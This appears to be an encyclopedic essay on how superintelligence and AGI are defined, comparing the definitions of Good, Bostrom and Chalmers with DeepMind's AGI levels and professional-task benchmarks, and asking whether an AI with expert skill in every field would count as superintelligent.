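# Whether expert-level general AI would be superintelligence, and how the term is defined

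## What superintelligence was first taken to mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability, well above that of humans in nearly every intellectual field. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and called it "ultraintelligent". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in the late 1990s, and later writers often repeat his wording. Most people who use the term agree that it means exceeding human ability, but they agree much less on which humans the machine has to outdo and by how much. This disagreement seldom shows until someone raises a borderline case.

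Whether expert-level general AI is a superintelligence depends on the definition, and sometimes on one word of it. Suppose that engineers build a system that is as good as a skilled professional in every cognitive field, but no better in any. It can draft contracts, read medical scans, audit accounts, teach history and write software, but it never produces an idea that a good working professional in the field would not have had. To begin with, suppose there is one copy, running at about the pace of a person. Nobody alive has this system's range, but in each field thousands of people are as good or better.

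The range matters because machines have long beaten people at single tasks. A pocket calculator or a chess program is *narrow*, meaning that it can handle only one kind of problem. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described *general* intelligence as requiring common sense and a working ability to learn, reason and plan across many subjects. Bostrom judged that essentially every system then in use was narrow, which was fair at the time but is not now. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) still classed generative AI as narrow, which is hard to reconcile with models that can debug a program, summarise a court ruling and prove a theorem.

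A general system that matches people is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define it as AI able to carry out any cognitive task that a human can, and they rightly complain that writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Both terms describe general systems, but they refer to different levels of ability, and an expert-level system falls somewhere between them.

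To draw the line for superintelligence, an author has to make four choices. The first is the *comparison class* the machine must beat, which might be a median adult, a skilled professional, the best expert, a large organisation or all of humanity. The second is the *margin*, since a machine can be slightly better than the best human lawyer or far better. The third is *breadth*, the share of fields in which the machine must reach the mark. If the definition says "every field", a single weakness disqualifies the machine. The fourth is whether to count speed, cost and number of copies. Two systems may produce identical work, but one may take a month and the other a minute, or one may exist once and the other a million times over. The expert-level system has full breadth by construction, so whether it counts as superintelligence depends almost entirely on the other three choices.

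### How far above the best human

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must be far better at every intellectual activity than the person who is best at it. The definition does not mention speed or numbers.

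Good needed a definition this demanding for his argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities also surpasses everyone at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought that people would need to invent nothing further after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He treated self-improvement as something a machine could go on to do because it met his definition, but some later writers include it in the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, reserve "ultraintelligence" for an AI that can improve its own architecture.

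An expert-level system does not meet Good's definition. It does not surpass clever people at their own work, let alone far surpass them, and its range does not help because Good's definition compares abilities activity by activity. Good's argument about machines designing better machines does not apply either. The system would be as useful as another competent engineer on the design team, but there is no assurance that it could design anything its makers could not.

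Good did not think the shortfall was large, though. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no mechanism for this, and in the same paper he judged an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, so his claim is best treated as a guess. It concerns how long a system would stay at expert level if someone spent more on it, and does not lower the level of ability required for ultraintelligence.

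Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept most of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine but used the term "superintelligence". He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields he listed were social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. "Practically" makes this a little looser than Good's "all", since a machine could do badly in a minor field and still qualify. But because the list includes social skills, a machine that is brilliant at mathematics and inept with people would not. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would have conscious experience.

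In *FAQ*, posted in August 1998, Bostrom wrote "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter than". The change is small and quite possibly unconsidered, but performance is a matter of what gets done, so a machine could outperform people simply by working faster, without being smarter. The wording makes no difference for a single expert-level AI working at human pace, because it is not smarter than the best human brains and does not outperform them.

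The best-known wording comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it in full. Bostrom tentatively applies the term to any mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is now with "humans" rather than the best brains. Read literally, and taking "humans" to mean ordinary adults, this definition includes an expert-level system. An ordinary adult cannot read a scan or draft a sound contract at all, so a system that does both to a professional standard greatly exceeds that adult, and the same is true in almost any field that takes years of training.

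Bostrom pretty clearly did not intend this. In the next chapter, the machine must again greatly outperform humans, but this time the best current human minds. The expert-level system at best matches those minds, and in most fields it does worse. Bostrom also excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it is smart only at chess. Deep Fritz is more or less the opposite of the expert-level system, because it outperforms humans by a wide margin but lacks breadth.

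Bostrom also compared human-level AI to a station on a railway line. Superhuman AI is the next stop, a short way on, and the train will probably not slow down as it passes through the first. The comparison shows that he considered human-level and superhuman AI distinct, even if one doubts that the second would follow so soon.

The same division appears in a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They first asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked how soon afterwards there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". An expert-level system would easily meet the first description but not the second. Both descriptions cover most professions, so they differ only in which humans the machine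 is compared with and whether it must greatly surpass them.

Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people, and 170 replied. Assuming that the first kind of machine existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that the second would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. These figures were 15% and 90% among people who had attended AGI conferences, the largest group of respondents, and 5% and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. So the respondents expected a gap, perhaps of decades. Their answers can't count as evidence that the word *ought* to have its boundary there, because Müller and Bostrom had already set that boundary in the questionnaire.

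Even these careful wordings were unclear. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. The authors later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine could meet one of these measures of breadth and fail the other.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers places an explicit step between human-level AI and superintelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, for one far beyond human level. He suggests defining "far" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

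The expert-level system is AI in Chalmers's sense. It is not AI+, because many people in any given field are still better than it, and it is nowhere near AI++. Chalmers's lowest category runs from the average person to the most intelligent and does not separate professionals from average adults, though later authors have divided the same range by percentiles. A machine that clearly outclassed the best human in every field, as a grandmaster outclasses a club player, would have a good claim to be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 wording. It would only be AI+ by Chalmers's mouse yardstick, with most of the distance to AI++ remaining.

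Chalmers wanted the extra step, as Good wanted a high bar, to set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. With three levels, the argument needs one premise to get to AI, a second to get from AI to AI+, and a third to get from AI+ to AI++, and a sceptic can attack each one separately. Chalmers defends the second and third, allowing decades for each step. He would not need to defend them if reaching expert level already counted as superintelligence.

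The comparison with a mouse assumes a scale of intelligence on which the distance from mouse to human can be measured and then added above the human level. Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming a measure that gives every system a value, and that someone might deny such a measure exists. Without the scale, "as far again" is only a vivid way of saying "a lot". *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, uses the phrase "intelligence of far greater than human levels", which does not include the mouse comparison.

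### Faster, more numerous, or smarter

A single copy of the expert-level system, running at human pace, would not be superintelligent under Good's definition, Bostrom's intended meaning or Chalmers's definition. Running it faster would not change the result for Chalmers, who stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent, so a faster system with no other relevant change is no more intelligent. Bostrom's book does let speed count. He admits that his general definition is still quite vague and distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, two of which do not require any single mind to think better than a person does.

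Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, compares this to baking in her notes, *Superintelligence 5*. A person can become a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything that a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain, which need not be a remarkable one. At ten thousand times normal speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

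Speed is the first way an expert-level system could qualify as a superintelligence. Such a system already does what a competent human intellect does in every field, so it fits the description if its owners can run it ten thousand times faster, even though a good professional could have produced all of its work given enough time. This fits uneasily with the general definition, which requires greatly outperforming the best human minds. A very fast professional outperforms them if performance means work per day, but much less obviously if it means the hardest problem one can solve at all. People disagree about whether speed alone can substitute for insight.

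Like Chalmers, Wilks (2019) was sceptical about speed. In a lecture at Gresham College, he found it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence. He argued that pattern recognition needs a large memory that can be searched efficiently, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by adding processors in parallel. Much earlier, Good had expected the components of computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need a vast number of parts working at once, as the brain has.

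These objections are about what makes a program clever, and they may well be right about that. Bostrom's speed form is about something slightly different, how much thinking gets done before the rest of the world has reacted. A rival firm or a foreign ministry facing ten thousand years of competent professional work, delivered within a year, would have reason to worry even if none of it was clever. Whether a reader sides with Chalmers and Wilks or with Bostrom depends on whether they want "superintelligence" to name a quality of mind or a power to affect events, and neither reading is a mistake about the facts.

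A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population, where no individual is cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and it produces new ideas and inventions extremely quickly.

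An expert-level system could also qualify in this way, by running as many copies. The number would have to be enormous, because the comparison is now with "any current cognitive system". That includes firms, research communities and humankind as a whole, which Bostrom counts as loose systems that solve intellectual problems. A few thousand copies would amount to a good-sized company, and Bostrom says that even a 50% larger human population would fall far short. He also notes that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that on that basis alone present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. If that is any guide, the copies would have to do the work of something like a thousand human populations. Fewer would be enough if each ran fast, or if they organised themselves better than people do.

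Bostrom's view, or at least his emphasis, changed between 1998 and 2014. His 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014, he allowed that a loosely connected population could qualify, but it would have to vastly outperform today's companies, so those companies do not qualify. A large group of AI copies would overcome the 1998 objection about conversation, since any one copy could hold one. But it would converse no better than a well-informed professional. The 1998 definition would probably still exclude it, because that definition requires far more than the best human brain can do in practically every field, including social skills.

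Adding copies of a system is not quite equivalent to speeding it up. A group helps only when someone can split the task into parts, and its members then lose time communicating. Grace points out in *Superintelligence 5* that someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only slightly sooner than one. She concludes that a fast system can probably do anything a comparable group can. The exception she thought of was a group's varied knowledge, though she thought a fast system might get the same benefit by trying different approaches in turn.

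The third form, *quality superintelligence*, is probably what most people have in mind when they hear the word "superintelligence". It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates "smarter" by comparing humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and chimpanzees stay far short of many human abilities however intensively people train them. Bostrom grants that humans also have a massive advantage in collective intelligence, but he thinks neither this nor speed fully explains the gap. A quality superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This is close to Chalmers's yardstick, though he uses different animals.

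Running faster or being copied would not give the expert-level system this form of superintelligence. By stipulation, its work is no better than a good professional's, and Bostrom doubts that quantity makes up for quality in every domain. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and it is hard to believe that an office building full of hack writers would have produced its equal. Bostrom suspects that some problems in science, strategy and philosophy also cannot be divided into parts that separate workers can solve and check, so any number of unenhanced humans might fail at them.

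According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the following chapter, Bostrom also describes levels above human ability. At one level, a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and "strong superintelligence" is higher still. An expert-level system that qualified as superintelligent only because faster hardware ran it at ten thousand times human speed could still be far below both levels. The book therefore uses the word in two senses, and such a system might satisfy only the one based on speed.

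Another argument for counting an expert-level system as superintelligent is that it could in time build something that plainly qualifies. Good's remark about doubling the cost suggests this, and Bostrom agrees that each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He calls this their *indirect reach*, as distinct from their *direct reach*, which is what they can do as they stand. But he notes that humans have the same indirect reach if they are ever able to build any form of superintelligence. By this argument, the engineers who built the expert-level system would also count as superintelligent.

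## What expert-level general ability means

A system "as good as a skilled professional" falls short of Good's or Bostrom's machines on any reading, but the phrase doesn't specify how far short. Some professionals are much better than others, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no "human level", since people differ so widely in any given kind of cognitive work. Anyone who defines expert-level AI has to choose a point within that range, and the main definitions use quite different points.

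### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Position* after reviewing nine existing definitions of AGI. It rates *performance*, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, separately from *generality*, the range of tasks it can do that well. A system can reach each level either in a narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

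| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
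| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

In September 2023 the authors put ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging AGI and left the higher general levels empty.

The percentiles in "Levels of AGI" count only people who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. This sets a much higher standard for a profession, because most people have never practised it. "Levels of AGI" does not always follow this rule. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert by comparing it with the general public, because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing hands, and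 it is much less clear that it belonged in the top tenth of working illustrators.

ASI is the top level of the scale, where a general system outperforms everyone. The definition doesn't specify by how much, so a system only slightly better than the best human at nearly every cognitive task would qualify. Good, Bostrom and Chalmers all required far more than that. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also do things no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but they do not require it. A 2026 paper from the same company, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), sets a higher bar, describing ASI as more capable than large organisations of people. Its co-authors include Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who both worked on the 2023 paper.

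Even with the lower bar, the expert-level system is not ASI. If its work matches that of the median practitioner in each field, it is Competent AGI, three levels below ASI. If its work matches that of the top tenth of practitioners, it is Expert AGI, two levels below ASI.

The framework is vaguer about breadth. A general system earns a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. The authors expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, and they don't give a number or a list of tasks. They also write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These two claims seem to conflict, unless the tester's examples have to be fairly numerous or fairly ordinary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason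 Gabriel raised in 2025. They criticised the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general with nothing in between, and proposed five levels of generality. The question of breadth matters more for real systems than for the test case, which covers every field.

Morris has since worked on two follow-up papers, and both change the 2023 comparison class. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues described generality as a floor, a measurable baseline from which a system's strengths may rise sharply while some abilities lag behind. They also let the tester choose the human comparison group, which can be a representative sample of adults, for which data are easier to find, or a sample of experts, which they consider especially useful where safety or economic effects are at stake. A claim that a model is "above the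 human average" therefore means little unless it specifies which group was used.

The second paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), changes more. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A tester would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats.

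The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of these people on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost any of them. But the 99th percentile of this group differs from the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the paper has no level for ASI. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to beat the best score in the sample, and noted that it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum. They also warn that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. The same difficulty affects the top of the 2023 scale. A chess program can play the strongest known players, but in most professions nobody has identified the best practitioner, so a tester could at best infer that a system is "better than 100%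 of humans".

### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also sets the bar below professional level. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper derives ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results, and adapts psychological tests designed for people to measure AI in each domain. Each domain is worth ten percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

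| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information from recent experience, such as a correction that a user made last week. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave 57% as the latest score. GPT-5 is several model generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to how current systems would score.

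Because each domain stops at ten points, the scale also can't measure ability beyond an educated adult's. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, which covers arithmetic to calculus. Genewein and colleagues list a harder result among the things AI systems have done in 2026, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. A model that can produce such a proof gets the same ten points in mathematics as GPT-5, and its extra ability there can't make up for a low score in memory.

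Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not the pooled knowledge of all of them, which they call a "superhuman aggregate". They call the result a definition of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system with a perfect score might therefore be unable to practise law or medicine, like most well-educated adults. The expert-level system, with professional skill in every field, is well past AGI by this definition.

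### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues liked this definition's focus on results, but pointed out that some abilities that seem part of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. They also worried that counting economic value would make AGI depend on deployment. They would call a system AGI if it could do the work, even though legal or ethical reasons might prevent its use.

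The charter does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Morris and colleagues match its definition to Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile, without explaining why. A more literal reader might think that a system outperforms humans at accountancy once it is better than the typical accountant, which would put the bar only just above Competent. The expert-level system equals good professionals but does not beat them, so on a strict reading of "outperform" it is not AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use a definition that they describe as similar to the charter's. Theirs requires a system to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so the expert-level system qualifies.

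METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a definition closer to the test case than any of these. By that definition, AGI can automate nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, even complicated projects that take months.

Because definitions of AGI differ so much, an announcement that it has arrived is hard to assess. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with the model GPT-6 Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view of Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That would count against calling Astra superintelligent. It is a much weaker reason to deny that Astra is AGI, because most definitions of AGI require less than matching a leading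 researcher at his own work.

### What it takes to beat a professional

None of these definitions includes a test of professional work. OpenAI built one in 2025, called GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). The occupations include software engineering, nursing and journalism. OpenAI wrote the tasks with people who had worked in these fields for an average of 14 years, and the answers are ordinary work products such as documents, slides and spreadsheets.

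According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, experienced professionals compare an AI's report with one that another professional produced for the same task and choose the better one. One task for investment bankers was to map out the competitors in last-mile delivery, the final stretch of a parcel's trip to the customer. OpenAI then averages a model's results over all 44 occupations to get the model's *win rate*.

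TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported the first published scores in 2025: 12.4% for GPT-4o, 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Early models lost most often because they did not follow instructions, for instance by leaving out a requested file. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. TechRadar describes the win rate as how often the AI did better than the expert, but OpenAI's headline figures also count ties.

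A win rate can serve as a rough percentile. If the professional's report is a random draw from the work that professionals produce on that task, the model's chance of winning is the share of that work its own report beats. By this measure, GPT-5.2 stood at about the 71st percentile on GDPval's tasks, or a little lower without the ties, which is above Competent and below Expert on the scale of Morris and colleagues. The measure is generous to the model because it ranks pieces of work rather than people, and even an excellent lawyer turns in some mediocre drafts. It is also harsh because professionals with 14 years of experience are probably better than the average member of their occupation.

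A model could also average 70.9% by winning nearly always in some occupations and losing badly in others, whereas expert-level *general* AI has to reach the standard in almost every field. Even a 100% win rate would show only that the model beat the professionals who took part. They may not include the best in their fields, so the result would not show superintelligence in the DeepMind sense.

The newest results, from 2026, use a different kind of score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses OpenAI's tasks, 220 of which are public, and gives models a command line and a web browser. It ranks the models through blind pairwise comparisons of their work, using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was first with 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a model rated *d* points above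 another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, so a model with a 90-point lead should win about 63% of the time. The ratings can show that one model has overtaken another, but a rating of 1890 can't be converted into a percentage of professionals beaten unless humans are rated on the same scale.

### A task and a job

Even a clear win on a GDPval task is some way from doing the whole job. Each task is self-contained, and the model gets a brief and some files and produces a finished product. A lawyer spends part of the week on work like that and the rest on cases that run for a year, in which the client changes her mind, the opponent reacts, and the lawyer often has to work out what the task is before starting it. METR's phrase about months-long projects covers these longer cases, which GDPval mostly leaves out.

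Newer tests have moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs one called AA-Briefcase, which covers long stretches of knowledge work. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points above its predecessor on it, though graders liked the presentation of its work less. On another test, which simulates business workflows, Astra came first with 69%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the model came closer to a perfect score in research-level mathematics than in simulated business workflows.

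Self-contained tasks also lack context that builds up over time. After a year in a firm, an employee knows which supplier is always late and what the finance director will refuse to sign. Some of this could go into a written brief, but much of it has never been written down. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or from the material in front of them, and think a robust system should keep learning and retain what it learns. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflects the same weakness.

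Reliability matters more in a job than in a comparison of single reports, because errors add up. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody catches them. Human professionals make mistakes at a similar rate, but they notice many of them and often know when a task is beyond their ability. Models are worse at this. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, Astra guessed on 51% of the questions that it could not answer correctly. Its predecessor guessed on 92%, so the rate is falling quickly, but it would still be unacceptable in a junior accountant.

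Somebody also has to take responsibility for the work. An engineer signs the drawings and can lose their licence if the bridge is unsafe. An AI can't do this at present, but I would not count its lack of a licence against its ability, because that reflects what the law allows, not what the system can do.

Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction between capability and deployment. But knowing when to stop and ask a colleague is a skill, and Morris and colleagues count it among the abilities a general system must have.

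In the test case, "as good as a skilled professional" therefore has to refer to whole jobs. A model that wins 90% of self-contained comparisons but loses track of a project in its third week is not yet expert-level general AI. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that their own tests cannot replace trying a system on the actual work it will do.

### Which lawyer?

The effect of the choice of comparison class is easiest to see in a single occupation. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, one million of whom are practising lawyers. Suppose also that lawyers can be ranked by the quality of their work, and that nobody outside the profession does legal work as well as the median lawyer. The numbers are invented, but the proportion of lawyers is realistic for a large rich country.

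| The system's legal work matches | Lawyers who are still better | Percentile among all adults | Level of performance in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median lawyer | 500,000 | 99.75 | Competent |
| A lawyer at the 90th percentile | 100,000 | 99.95 | Expert |
| A lawyer at the 99th percentile | 10,000 | 99.995 | Exceptional |
| Nobody, because it beats every lawyer | 0 | 100 | Superhuman |

Compared with the general public, all four systems look almost the same. Even the first beats more than 99% of adults at legal work, so someone who compares AI with ordinary people could call it superhuman at law even though half a million lawyers are better at it. The four systems would be very hard to tell apart with a test based on a representative sample of adults, because a sample of a thousand people would contain about five lawyers.

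Lawyers vary widely in ability. The median lawyer is a skilled professional, good enough for most clients who need a lease checked or a will drawn up. "Top expert" is a less precise term. If it means the 99th percentile, this country has 10,000 top experts, and a company fighting for its survival in court would still want to choose carefully among them. The best human lawyer is probably several people, since the best drafter of contracts may be a poor advocate.

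The expert-level system belongs in the first or second row. Forecasters have also picked different rows. The expert panel LEAP uses a 90th-percentile threshold, while the AI Futures Project's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" must at least match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

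## Whether expert skill in every field at once is already superhuman

Ranking an expert-level system against lawyers, then doctors, then accountants leaves out the oddest thing about it, which is that the same system appears in every ranking. Some people think this range is enough to make it a superintelligence, even though it never beats the best practitioner at anything. Their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

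1. No human is an expert in every field.
2. A system that is an expert in every field therefore has an ability that no human has.
3. A system whose general ability goes beyond any human's is a superintelligence.
4. So expert-level general AI is a superintelligence.

The best-known statement of the conclusion is Remark V, a brief comment in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, "would arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence". They place it between their AGI, which matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and their ASI, which outperforms large groups of experts. They give no argument for the remark, and they don't name the level in between because their paper doesn't need a name for it. They seem to be conceding that the term could apply this broadly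 more than taking a position they would defend, since everywhere else in the paper "ASI" has the higher meaning.

*Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human and ASI as performing at the level of "an expert human in practically any field". A system with expert skill in every field at once is therefore ASI by definition. But the fifty developments that Thompson lists as signs of ASI include a new chemical element, the end of crime and travel faster than light, and a system that only matched today's experts would be no closer to most of these than those experts are. The list opens with an AI improving its own hardware and code, so perhaps Thompson expects a system that meets his definition to become much stronger before it achieves most of the others.

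*Keep the Future Human* describes "full" AGI as working at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. It says that no human has this type of intelligence and that such a system could be called "super-human", but it reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms human experts collectively.

### Ten fields in one person

We can safely say that no human is an expert in every field, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose everyone in the world took a test in each of ten fields, and that performance in one field was unrelated to performance in the others. The chance of a person scoring in the top tenth in all ten would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10 billion. Among 8 billion people, the expected number who did so would be 0.8, and the chance of there being at least one would be only slightly better than half.

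The top tenth of everybody is also a lenient standard for a profession. In the earlier example of a country with a million lawyers among 200 million adults, the top tenth of lawyers make up one adult in 2,000. If other professions are as selective, and skill in each is independent, the chance of being in the top tenth of three professions is 1 in 8 billion, so about one person alive would qualify.

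Skills are correlated, though. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman explains in Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* that people who do well on one test of reasoning tend to do well on quite different ones. This makes all-rounders much more common than they would be if skills were independent. If scores in the ten fields followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 1 person in 620, or some 13 million people, would be in the top tenth in all ten. With perfect correlation, the number would be 800 million.

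Those 13 million people have the aptitude for ten professions, but few of them have time to learn more than two. Kaufman notes that greatness in any domain takes years of deliberate practice, as well as teachers and gatekeepers who let a newcomer in. At seven years per field, ten fields take seventy years, and the earliest skills would fade long before the last was learned. Training also lowers the correlation between skills in different fields, because time spent on surgery can't be spent on contract law. Probably no one is an expert in all ten fields, and certainly no one is an expert in every field.

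Kaufman leaves open whether polymaths are rare because mastering several domains takes longer than a lifetime or because genius is specific to a domain. The answer affects how impressive an expert-level system's range is. If time is the only obstacle, the system has the skills a bright person would have after a few thousand years of study. If talent is specific to a domain, no amount of study would give a person the same range.

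### One mind and a university

Nobody is expert in every field, but a system that is might only combine abilities that different people already have. Calling it "beyond any human" is therefore ambiguous. The phrase could mean that whichever person one picks, the system is better than that person in some fields, or that there is a field in which the system is better than everybody. The system passes the first, weaker test in hundreds of fields for any given person, but by stipulation it doesn't pass the second. Language models already pass the weaker test in one area, since they know more languages than any human, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* Few people would call them superintelligent for that reason alone, because for each language there are millions of people who know it as well or better.

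A university also passes the weaker test, since it employs experts in nearly every field, but by most definitions it is not a superintelligence. So the argument is incomplete without a reason why it matters that one mind holds all the knowledge.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started from a patient's first symptoms, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Paired with OpenAI's o3 model, it was right in 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one physicians with between 5 and 20 years of experience averaged 20%. King and Nori attribute the gap to AI's ability to combine a family doctor's breadth with a specialist's depth, which they say no single physician can do across the whole series of cases.

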